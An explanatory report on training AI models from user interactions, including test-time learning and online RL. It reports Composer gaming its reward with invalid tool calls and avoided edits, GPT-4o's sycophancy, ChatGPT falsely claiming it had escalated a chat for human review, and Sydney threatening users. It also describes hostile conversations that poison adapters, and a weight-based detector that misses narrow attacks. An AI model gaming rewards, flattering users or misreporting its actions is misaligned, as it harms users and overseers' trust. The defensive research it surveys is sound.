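A hostile user could benefit from the same relation. If a model trains on several messages about a harmful subject, it may become more likely to give a helpful answer to a later request on that subject. But it may also become more likely to refuse, and the formula does not determine which of the two likelihoods increases more.

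### Why developers want it

Users in medicine or agriculture use terms that are rare in general training data, and a company seldom has a large set of correct answers for every field. Hu and colleagues train a model on the questions alone, and report at least 20% better performance on specialised knowledge. They train a small adapter because this causes less forgetting than updating all the weights.

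Long documents are another reason to train a model during use. The model in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* attends directly only to the latest 8,000 tokens. It also trains on the text in blocks of 1,000 tokens, so older passages still influence it through its weights. Compressing text into the weights loses detail. According to VentureBeat, a standard model was far better at finding one isolated fact, such as a passcode, in a long text.

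Some researchers want models that adapt to individual users. MIT News describes a method in which a model writes study sheets from what a user tells it and trains on them to retain the information permanently. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that takes its training signal from the user's next message, which often shows what was wrong with the previous reply. According to the paper, this method cannot by itself distinguish a well-meant correction from a hostile one.

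There is no public evidence that any major chatbot used test-time learning by late 2026. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, found no commercial interface for it and had to use a fine-tuning service instead. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes caution about test-time learning to forgetting, since a model that learns new tasks tends to get worse at old ones. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, cite two other obstacles, incompatible model designs and inefficient computation.

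Commercial products can personalise replies with saved notes instead of training the model. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which takes notes on users' preferences and feedback. But research systems are getting closer to products. *CLaaS* (2026) presents software that collects an agent's attempts at tasks through an ordinary chat interface and trains the model on them during deployment.

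### The same messages with updating on and off

*Adaptation or Poisoning?* tested four open models on 100 hostile twelve-message sequences, each ending in a different harmful request. Each model received every sequence twice, once with updating and once with fixed weights. In the updated sessions, the adapter trained on the first eleven messages but not on the final request. The models wrote their own replies throughout, so the two versions of a conversation could diverge.

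Another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored each final reply from 1 to 10, and a score of at least 7 counted as harmful compliance. It agreed with human labels on 96% of 200 replies. In all eight disagreements, it counted a harmless reply as harmful. If most of these errors came from updated sessions, they would somewhat exaggerate the effect of updating.

The table shows how often the models complied. "Single reply" means the reply the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. For the other measure, the researchers sampled ten more replies and counted a request as successful if at least one was harmful.

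| Model | Single reply, fixed weights | Single reply, updating | At least one of ten, fixed weights | At least one of ten, updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

Updating raised compliance by an average of 13 percentage points for single replies and about 22 points for the best of ten. With only 100 sequences, a 10-point gap on one model could be due to chance, but compliance rose in all four models on both measures.

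The larger figure partly reflects the number of attempts. Among the ten random replies, the average share that was harmful rose by 13.5 points, close to the result for single replies. For Llama with fixed weights, 14% of the random replies were harmful, and they all came from 20% of the requests. Updating the weights raised the share of harmful replies to 28% and spread them over 51% of the requests, which means that many requests that had failed in all ten attempts now succeeded at least once.

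These models have roughly 4 to 8 billion weights, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning in the two that offer it. They used one update rule throughout. The effect could be much larger or smaller in a frontier model or with another rule.

### Context against weights

The same researchers then tested different combinations of conversation and weights. They gave Qwen3-8B the final request with no earlier conversation, with the conversation from the fixed-weight session, or with the one from the updated session. They tested each of these with the original weights and with the adapter from the end of the updated session. Each cell gives the rate for single replies, then the rate for at least one of ten replies.

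| Conversation before the final request | Original weights | With the trained adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% / 5% | 8% / 35% |
| From the fixed-weight session | 59% / 67% | 66% / 71% |
| From the updated session | 60% / 80% | 73% / 85% |

For single replies, the model complied 1% of the time with neither a conversation nor updates, 8% with updates alone, 59% with a conversation alone and 73% with both, in the updated session. Most of the rise therefore came from the context, and the updates added a moderate amount. An attacker could have obtained that larger part from a model whose weights never change.

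Measured in log-odds, as in the introduction, the conversation alone raises compliance by about 5.0 and the adapter alone by about 2.2. If these effects simply added up, the combined rate would be about 93%. The measured combined rates are 66% and 73%, so the adapter adds only 0.3 to 0.6 once a conversation is present. These numbers are imprecise because the rates cover 100 different requests and the 1% is a single request. Some overlap between the two effects is plausible, because both come from the same eleven messages and, as explained in the theory section, context can itself act like a temporary change of weights.

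Weight updates matter more when an attacker can try repeatedly. With no earlier conversation in the context, the chance of at least one harmful reply in ten attempts was 5% with the original weights and 35% with the adapter. An attacker who opened a new chat would normally lose everything gained in the old one, but would keep this higher chance if the service carried the adapter over.

Discarding the adapter in the middle of a conversation may not undo its effect, because the replies it influenced remain in the transcript. When the researchers gave the original weights the conversation from the updated session, at least one of ten replies was harmful for 80% of requests, compared with 67% for the conversation from the session without updates. So 13 of the 18 points gained by updating on this measure remained after the adapter was removed. For single replies, the difference was only one point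 (60% against 59%). A service that finds a corrupted adapter should therefore discard the conversation as well.

### What the adapter has to train on

Training might make a model less safe by disturbing its weights, whatever the training text. To test this, the researchers kept the hostile conversation the same but trained the adapter on other messages, which never appeared in the context. The table gives averages over the four models.

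| What the adapter trained on | Single reply | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed weights) | 34% | 44% |
| The hostile messages | 47% | 66% |
| Harmless messages on the same subject | 34% | 44% |
| Harmful messages on another subject | 35% | 48% |
| Harmless messages on another subject | 32% | 44% |

Only training on the hostile messages produced a large rise in compliance. Training on harmful text about other subjects, or on harmless text about the same subject, left compliance close to its level with fixed weights. Individual models varied more than the averages. For example, harmless text about the same subject raised Llama's single-reply rate from 15% to 23% and lowered Gemma's from 13% to 8%.

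Updating did not consistently raise compliance in two other kinds of hostile conversation, whose earlier messages contain no openly harmful text. With one kind, average compliance for single replies fell from 34% to 29%. With the other, which the researchers tested on 200 harmful goals, updating changed every rate by 2.5 points or less. This fits the result with replacement text, but these conversations had only five messages and so four updates instead of eleven, which may explain part of the difference.

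Shuffling the first eleven messages also reduced average compliance for single replies, to 21% with fixed weights and 30% with updating. The adapter trained on the same messages as before, so the effect of training on hostile text depends partly on how the conversation unfolds. Sending Qwen3-8B the final request twelve times in a row produced even lower compliance, at 2% with fixed weights and 1% with updating.

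The change in the weights was also narrow. Tested with no conversation in the context, an adapter trained on eleven hostile messages raised Qwen3-8B's compliance with the request it had trained towards from 1% to 8%. Compliance with the other 99 requests averaged only 2.1%. In this design, the change could not affect other users because each session had its own adapter.

### Other ways of updating

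The danger depends on what the service lets a user put into the training step. Antonelli and colleagues studied systems that train briefly before each answer and then restore the original weights. In the version closest to ordinary chat, the model trained only on the request it was about to answer. The chance of at least one harmful reply among ten rose from 4% to 17% on average, even though the request contained no trick. For Qwen3-8B, the chance rose from 0% to 16% after one training step but was back at 2% after five, so more training is not always worse.

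This version had little effect on larger models. Llama 3 70B rose from 4% to at most 8%, and Qwen3 32B never rose above its initial 2%. But when the attacker could also supply example answers for training, the average passed 90% and the larger models became vulnerable too. On a commercial fine-tuning service, training on the request alone had no effect on GPT-OSS 120B, a much larger open model, while training on supplied examples made it comply with nearly every request. A large model is therefore safer if users control only their own messages, at least over a few training steps. Antonelli and colleagues did not test whether updates that build up over a long session would change this.

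They also found that the effect can be overestimated, because training on a single request can make a model produce gibberish or repeat a phrase that sounds like agreement. A standard judge model classified all 50 such outputs they tested as harmful. They added a check for meaningless replies, without which some success rates would have been up to 13 points too high.

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), studied a method that uses agreement among a model's own answers as the training signal. The model answers a question dozens of times, the software treats the most common answer as correct, and training makes that answer more likely. They trained models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights this way on competition mathematics problems with harmful requests mixed in.

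The updates mostly strengthened whatever the model already tended to do. Training cut a small Qwen model's compliance with one set of harmful requests from 27% to 5%, because refusals were usually the majority in the vote. Another Qwen model's compliance with a different set rose from 82% to 94%. Training strengthened refusals more than harmful answers because refusals tend to end in the same few words, so the vote counts them as the same answer.

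Hostile requests could therefore make a model both safer and less accurate. Training on mathematics alone raised Llama 3B's score from 22% to 31.5%, but when the training also included harmful requests, the score was only about 18% to 22%. Adding 50 ordinary instructions to the mathematics raised the same model's compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 20%, apparently because it learned to follow instructions more readily.

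Unlike the session adapters, these updates build up over a stream of questions. If the stream came from many users, one person's hostile requests could lower the quality of everyone's answers. The harm could spread as widely as harm from later training on users' chats, but it would happen sooner.

### Safeguards for updates during use

A service can screen messages before it trains on them. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* used Qwen3Guard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, to check each of the first eleven messages separately. It flagged all 100 hostile sequences before the final request, on average at about the seventh message. Ending the session when a message was flagged would have stopped every attack, although the adapter would typically have trained on five or six hostile messages by then.

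The result is encouraging, but the attackers did not try to avoid the screen. The test also covered only hostile sequences, so it does not show how often the screen would interrupt harmless conversations. The controls are somewhat reassuring too, because in these tests updating clearly raised compliance only when the adapter trained on openly harmful text about the subject, which a screen can usually recognise. Someone may still find wording that passes the screen and shifts the weights.

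The other approach is to inspect the weights after training. Antonelli and colleagues proposed keeping a private list of 100 harmful requests, each with the opening of an answer that complies. If an update makes these openings easier for the model to predict, it has probably weakened the model's refusals. Write D for the fall in perplexity on one item. The detector's score is

d = average of D / standard deviation of D

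and the service rejects updates whose score exceeds a threshold, between 0.56 and 0.91 depending on the model. In their tests on four models, the detector caught every hostile update and gave false alarms on at most 2% of harmless ones. They warned that an attacker who knew or guessed the list could probably evade it.

Such knowledge proved unnecessary. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* applied the detector to Qwen3-8B, comparing the weights at the start and end of each session. The detector flagged none of the 100 hostile sessions, including the 73 in which the model had complied with the final request. Adjusting the threshold did not help.

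The detector failed because the change was narrow. Suppose an update lowers the perplexity of one item on the list by 50 and leaves the other 99 alone. The average fall is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 5, so the score is 0.1. A fall of 500 on that item would give the same score. The detector works when an update weakens refusals in general, as the updates in Antonelli and colleagues' tests did, but misses an update that affects only one subject. Checking every update separately worked no better. At the original threshold, it flagged 80% of hostile sessions and 81% of ordinary ones.

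Khattar and colleagues tried a simpler rule in their mathematics setting: they withheld any reward unless the majority answer was a number. This stopped plain harmful requests from changing the model, but prompts written to satisfy the rule still changed it.

Developers can also limit which weights the service may change. The method in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* updates layers only in the last quarter of the network and keeps a fixed layer beside each one to preserve what the model learned in training. This protects the model's general knowledge, but the model can still become more likely to use it in harmful ways.

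*RADE* (2026) recommends that a service first put new information into stored notes or searchable documents and observe how the model uses it. The service would train the model on that information only if it proves stable, and would run tests before each release. This restores the pause before the weights change, which test-time learning removes. The approach suits slow changes, such as shifts in a user's preferences, better than long documents, where the model has to learn the text before it can answer the next question about it.

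## Public systems that were trained on what users did

In a laboratory, researchers know which messages are hostile and can train the same model with and without them. A company that runs a public service often can't tell which users are hostile, and it rarely publishes such a comparison. Outsiders therefore rely heavily on what the company chooses to disclose. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the most famous case, is one of the least well documented.

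### Tay: repeating or learning

Microsoft released Tay, a bot that talked like a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within 16 hours it had posted more than 96,000 tweets. Some were racist or sexist, or denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft took the bot offline.

Many of Tay's worst posts required no learning. If a user told Tay "repeat after me", it posted whatever text came next (Walker, 2016). According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft had apparently not installed automated filters for racist labels or common expletives. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of users' words. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a post on a security blog, cites that search to argue that users never taught Tay anything. Tay could copy an insult using only the text of one exchange, and the copy reached a large audience because Tay posted in public.

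Some of Tay's offensive remarks were answers to users' questions. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. In an example from The Guardian, which flyingpenguin also quotes, a user asked during a long and fairly banal conversation whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. Tay could have picked up such remarks from the text Microsoft trained it on before launch, from earlier messages in the same conversation, or from other users during the day. It is impossible to tell which from a single post. To find out, somebody would have had to ask Tay the same questions in many new conversations, at launch and again hours later, and nobody can do that now.

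Microsoft's staff made the record even harder to interpret by deleting offensive tweets during the day. A Washington Post journalist suspected them of editing replies too, because Tay gave several people almost identical answers about one controversy. Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online a week later, and it posted about smoking drugs before getting stuck in a loop. Outsiders do not know whether that version had kept anything from the first day.

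Microsoft had encouraged people to think that Tay learned from them. Fortune quotes its launch pitch as "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." After Microsoft withdrew Tay, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, and the company said that the attackers had exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft appears never to have disclosed what the vulnerability was, or whether Tay saved users' phrases, updated its weights or did neither. So although Tay is good evidence that organised users can make an unfiltered bot publish abuse, it only weakly supports the claim that they can train one.

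### False reports to Gmail's spam filter

The clearest public record of organised poisoning concerns Gmail's spam filter, which learns partly from users' reports that messages in the spam folder are not spam. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly submitted huge numbers of these reports about real spam to try to shift the boundary the filter learns between good and bad mail. Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, counted at least four large campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

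Spammers have an easier task than people who want to poison a chatbot with votes, because they write the bad content themselves and only need to get it mislabeled, while voters have to wait for the model to produce it. A spam filter also has only two possible answers, so pushing it away from "spam" pushes it towards "not spam".

Bursztein did not disclose how many false reports arrived or whether the filter let more spam through as a result. The method can work in principle. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. Gmail is a harder target because it combines several classifiers with a reputation system and other detectors, so a spammer who skews one of them may still fail.

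Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute to training, or giving each further report from the same user less weight. This is the same idea as the limit on votes per account discussed earlier for chatbots. Its main weakness, according to Bursztein, is that attackers can buy more accounts and internet addresses. Limits on these are a major reason why criminals trade in them, and the black market is very active. A limit therefore makes an attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

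The company can also test the new filter without knowing which reports were false. It can run the new filter on the same mail as the old one, without applying the new filter's decisions, and see how much the two differ. It can also keep a "golden dataset", a fixed collection of attacks and normal messages that every new version must classify correctly before release.

### BlenderBot 3 and a partly hostile public

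Meta published much more about BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights that it opened to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. The bot could search the internet and save notes about a user, and people could rate each message. Within days, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported signs of anti-Semitism and apparent uncertainty about whether Joe Biden was president.

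*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) states in a footnote that Meta would train on conversations later, in large batches, and that "the model is not updated online". The chatbot's early offensive replies, which people who remembered Tay might have blamed on the public, must therefore have come from weights trained before the launch, combined with whatever was in the context, including search results and saved notes.

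Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that users flagged 0.11% of the bot's messages as inappropriate in the first 70,000 conversations. Such flags miss many inappropriate messages because most users never flag anything. Meta later paid people to judge a sample of messages collected up to mid-November, and they found 1.1% inappropriate, about ten times the share that users had flagged.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) is that later analysis, and it covers 227,637 conversations. It counts a conversation as adversarial if an automatic safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages. By this rule, 26% of the conversations were adversarial, and they contained 29% of the messages people wrote. The paid judges found 2.4% of the bot's messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 0.59% in the others. The deployed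 model was mostly the same in both, so the difference fits the laboratory evidence that context alone can make replies worse. But part of the difference may come from the definition, because flags on the bot's own messages made a conversation more likely to count as adversarial.

The amount of hostility depended on publicity. A small advertising trial before the release produced far fewer adversarial conversations than the public launch did. After the launch and press coverage, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook and Meta's chief executive.

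Users who were hostile in conversation mostly still rated replies in good faith. In ordinary conversations, the paid judges approved of 91.7% of the replies that users had liked and 84.8% of those that users had not rated. In adversarial conversations the figures were 80.9% and 76.6%, so a thumbs-up was still somewhat informative, though less than usual. Filtering out everyone who tries to provoke a chatbot into swearing would therefore discard useful ratings.

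Even honest votes were a rough guide to quality. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a message was good. It was right 80.7% of the time when trained on 94,428 votes from users, and removing the votes of users who often disagreed with its predictions raised this only to 82%. When trained on 22,928 judgements from paid raters, it was right 88.8% of the time. Adding the filtered user votes to the paid judgements raised accuracy to 89.2%.

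### Telling helpers from trolls

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied how to recognise users who try to mislead the training. They trained a small classifier on messages that simulated users had labelled as safe or unsafe. Half of these users were honest "helpers" and half were "trolls". Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user.

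Their most successful filter divides the data into parts. For each part, it trains a model on the other parts and compares the model's predictions with the users' labels in that part. The filter removes all data from users whose labels disagree with the predictions too often, and only the disagreeing labels from the remaining users. The table gives the final classifier's error rate, and the rate when the researchers used their knowledge of the simulation to remove every wrong label.

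| What the trolls do | No filter | User and message filter | All wrong labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse 80% of their labels | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Send only subtle unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |
| Nothing (all users are helpers) | 4% | 5% | 4% |

The filter works because trolls tend to repeat themselves. One odd label could be a mistake, but eight odd labels out of ten from the same user are suspicious. When everyone is honest, the filter raises the error only slightly, from 4% to 5%.

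It fails against the trolls in the fourth row, whom Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, and none of the other five filters they tried did better than no filter. They suggest this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages to contradict the trolls. A user who votes for a false claim about an obscure subject, as in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, has a similar advantage.

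Xu and colleagues at Meta used a simpler rule when they trained the improved chatbot, BlenderBot 3x. They discarded positive examples from any user who had written unsafe messages. They labelled the rest with their classifiers, then trained the model to produce more replies like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. After three rounds, paid judges approved of 94.4% of its replies, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and the share they found inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%.

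In trials on a smaller version of the model, with 3 billion weights, training it to imitate everything that people wrote in the same data lowered its quality score from 83.3% to 79.0%. Training directly on users' votes brought no significant gain. Training with labels from a classifier raised the score to 90.4%, but the score came from the same classifier.

The improvement from 85.3% to 94.4% was measured on 213 conversations that were harmless up to the reply, so it doesn't show how the new model behaved in hostile ones. Results from the small version give some indication. In the most hostile conversations, 64.2% of its replies were safe before training on the public's data and 59.8% afterwards, even though its general quality had improved. Xu and colleagues then added examples that taught it to change the subject politely after an unsafe message, along with counterexamples from harmless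 conversations, and the safe share rose to 99.6%. Meta's safety classifier helped choose the training examples and also graded the result, so the true figure may be lower.

BlenderBot 3x is still the best public evidence that a developer can train on conversations with a partly hostile public and end up with a better chatbot. Meta released the conversations and ratings, so other researchers can check the analysis. But few if any of those users seem to have been trying to poison the training, so the case is weak evidence of how well the method would work against an organised campaign.

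### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Ratings from ordinary users, not attackers, contributed to this behaviour.

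The update combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought users' ratings had probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

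A small calculation shows how this can happen without any change in how people vote. Suppose that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-ups, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the developer multiplies the thumbs score by a weight w and adds it to the main score, the totals are

honest reply: 0.8 + 0.5w

flattering reply: 0.6 + 0.9w

In this invented example, the developer sets w, the weight given to users' ratings. Training favours the honest reply when w is below 0.5 and the flattering one when w is above 0.5, so raising w from 0.4 to 0.6 would reverse the result.

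OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The later account is more detailed but does not show how much each cause contributed. OpenAI did not report results for versions trained without the thumbs signal or without the other changes, and outsiders cannot run that comparison. OpenAI also said that saved memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

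Before the update's release, automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

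The user trial was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the measures it uses in such trials, so a model trained to win more thumbs-ups was likely to do well. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, but this model harmed well-meaning users by pleasing them. Williams and colleagues had found the same weakness in simulation the year before, when standard tests missed the harm caused by training on users' approval.

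OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of completing the release. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the standing instructions in every user's context, which reduced much of the harm without changing the model's weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let personality or reliability problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

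### Cursor's rapid training cycle

Cursor trains on users' behaviour far more often than OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how it began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

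0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab should make a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The team needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint and collect data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so programmers gained mainly by seeing fewer unwanted ones.

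Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that writes and edits code on request. The company can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues report that in a trial of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and replies came 10.3% faster. They give no margins of error, and outsiders cannot repeat the trial. The gains are modest, but they could accumulate over many updates, since the process can run several times a day.

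The same process twice taught Composer to avoid bad scores instead of doing better work. Composer reads files and runs programs by writing commands called tool calls. Cursor's software originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by writing invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

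The second fault was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Tab's simplified reward creates the same incentive. A suggestion with a 10% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.15, so making no suggestion, which earns zero, is better. Cursor wanted Tab to hold back in such cases, but a programmer who asks Composer for an edit usually wants one. The team saw through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

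Both faults arose without hostile users. People reacted honestly, and the software turned their reactions into scores that rewarded the wrong thing. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than in simulated tests, because people trying to finish their work will notice and complain. That is plausible for code, which often fails visibly, but less reassuring for personal advice, where users may be pleased with a bad answer, as the GPT-4o update showed. Cursor has not described any attempt to poison its training, so its record does not show how well the process would withstand one.

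### What limits one person's influence

Pooling many people's data reduces each person's influence. If one user supplies 100 of a million ratings, and all million concern the same broad behaviour, such as politeness, that user's share is 0.01% and will have almost no effect. Cursor's team found that even honest signals were so noisy that the team needed large batches to see progress.

Dilution gives less protection on narrow subjects, as the laboratory tests of poisoning suggested, and it fails when many people push the system in the same direction. Gmail's attackers coordinated to do this, but ChatGPT's users did it without coordinating because many people like agreeable replies.

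Tests before release can stop a bad checkpoint, whatever made it bad, but only if they measure the relevant fault. OpenAI compared the new GPT-4o with the old one and found that users liked the new version, but this did not measure the fault. A golden dataset like the one Bursztein recommends has the same limitation. It can show that a filter still recognises known kinds of spam, or that a chatbot still refuses known kinds of dangerous request, but it would not detect a planted falsehood about a subject outside the dataset.

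Restoring an old checkpoint completely removes a change from the weights, provided that somebody notices the change and knows which checkpoint came before it. The GPT-4o fault was easy to notice because it affected conversations on almost any subject. A fault confined to one obscure subject, or to a small group of susceptible users, could last much longer. A company that released a checkpoint every five hours could have about 34 after a week, and returning to the first would also discard a week of improvements. Unless the company removed the ratings that caused the fault or changed how it used them, the next round of training could bring the fault back. A rollback also cannot undo an abusive post or bad advice that a user has already followed.

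### Which chatbots train on conversations

The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all permit training on conversations from personal accounts. For Claude, this is a fairly recent default. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reported that Anthropic would begin using chats from 25 September 2025 unless users turned the setting off; previously, they had to turn it on. The current rules are in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* and Google's privacy notice for Gemini, which extends the company's uses of people's data to its generative AI models. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies, quotes the part of Google's notice about opting out.

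| Chatbot | When the company may train on personal chats | How to opt out | Main exceptions after opting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | By default on Free, Plus and Pro | In Settings, under Data controls, turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Conversations in which the user rates a reply, and some cybersecurity sessions under special access |
| Claude | Unless the user turns the setting off, on Free, Pro and Max | In Settings, under Privacy, turn off "Help Improve our AI models" | Material sent as feedback, and chats flagged for safety review |
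| Gemini | When "Keep Activity" is on | Turn off "Keep Activity" in Gemini Apps Activity | Feedback that the user chooses to send |

By default, OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API. It also does not train on temporary chats in ChatGPT, unless the user saves one as a regular chat.

When a user opts out, Anthropic stops using their stored chats in new training runs, but the chats remain in models it has already trained and in runs that have already started. A ChatGPT user who has opted out may still send an entire conversation to training by pressing thumbs-down on one reply.

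These policies set out what the companies may do, but not how many chats go into a particular model, how much a thumbs-up counts, or what filters the data passes through. Anthropic says it separates chats from the user's ID before using them. This protects privacy, but the best filters in Ju and colleagues' study compare many examples from the same person. To use them, a company would have to filter the chats before removing the ID, or replace the ID with an anonymous label. Anthropic does not say whether it does either.

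Opting out of training also doesn't protect users from what the model learns from other people. Someone who wants to influence the training can stay opted in.

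## Public chatbots with fixed weights: long chats, stored memory and mistaken explanations

The weights of the large public chatbots stay fixed during a chat, so a user's messages can change only the context. Even so, people have reported chats in which a polite assistant became hostile or helped build up a user's delusion. These reports involve real people, unlike laboratory tests with simulated users. But most of these chats became public because something went badly wrong, and nobody could rerun them under other conditions to find out why.

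### Bing's "Sydney"

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Within days, users were posting chats in which the bot called itself Sydney, an internal code name, and insulted or threatened them. During a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, it said it loved him and insisted that he did not love his wife.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the preview's first week, traced the chatbot's problems to sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft thought a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Both explanations concern the context. Microsoft added that such replies took a lot of prompting, so most users would never see them.

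Microsoft then limited chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, and cleared the context after each session. The limits had little effect on most users, since Microsoft's data showed that the vast majority got their answer within five turns and only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. Others complained, and Microsoft gradually raised the session limit to 30 turns. In a follow-up post, it attributed the original limits to "a handful of cases" and conceded that its internal testing would not typically have found chats that long.

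Microsoft did not publish how often the bot gave bad replies before and after the limit, and it also changed the bot's standing instructions, so outsiders cannot tell how much the limit helped.

A search result could also lead to hostile replies, without a long quarrel. Marvin von Hagen, a user who had published the bot's confidential instructions, asked it what it thought of him. The bot searched the web, which brought his post into its context, and then threatened him.

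The public did not create Sydney's manner either. In November 2022, a user of an earlier test version had posted similar rants from the chatbot on Microsoft's support forum. The tendency must therefore have come from the model's training or its instructions, and users brought it out after the February 2023 launch.

### Allan Brooks's million words

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, became convinced that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT had encouraged him for about three weeks. Their exchange took 300 hours and ran to more than a million words (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

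Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission and ran some of them through classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had built to study users' emotional well-being. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers labeled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that the user was unique, according to the news report *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*.

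These figures show how one-sided the exchange was, but not whether it got worse with length. Finding that out would require comparing early messages with late ones, and both with other people's chats. The million words also could not all have influenced any one reply. The 128,000-token window in the introduction's example holds about 96,000 words, less than a tenth of the total. With a window of that size, each reply would have depended on any saved notes and the most recent text, which included many of the chatbot's own expressions of agreement.

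Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks break free. Gemini did not have the three weeks of excited conversation in its context, but it was also a different model, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

The end of the transcript shows that people cannot always trust a chatbot's account of itself. Brooks asked ChatGPT to report its own behaviour to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally", and later that it had submitted several critical flags and that the chat was marked for human review. None of this was true. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports OpenAI's confirmation that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a chat. The claims were convincing enough that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, contacted the company to check whether ChatGPT had gained the ability.

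A chatbot's statement that a user has taught it something, or that it has changed, is not reliable evidence of either. The model produces such statements the same way it produces any other text, and it has no record of its past weights to check.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff. Their first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. The next gave general advice about errors and suggested pressing thumbs-down on bad answers from ChatGPT.

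### OpenAI's statement about long chats

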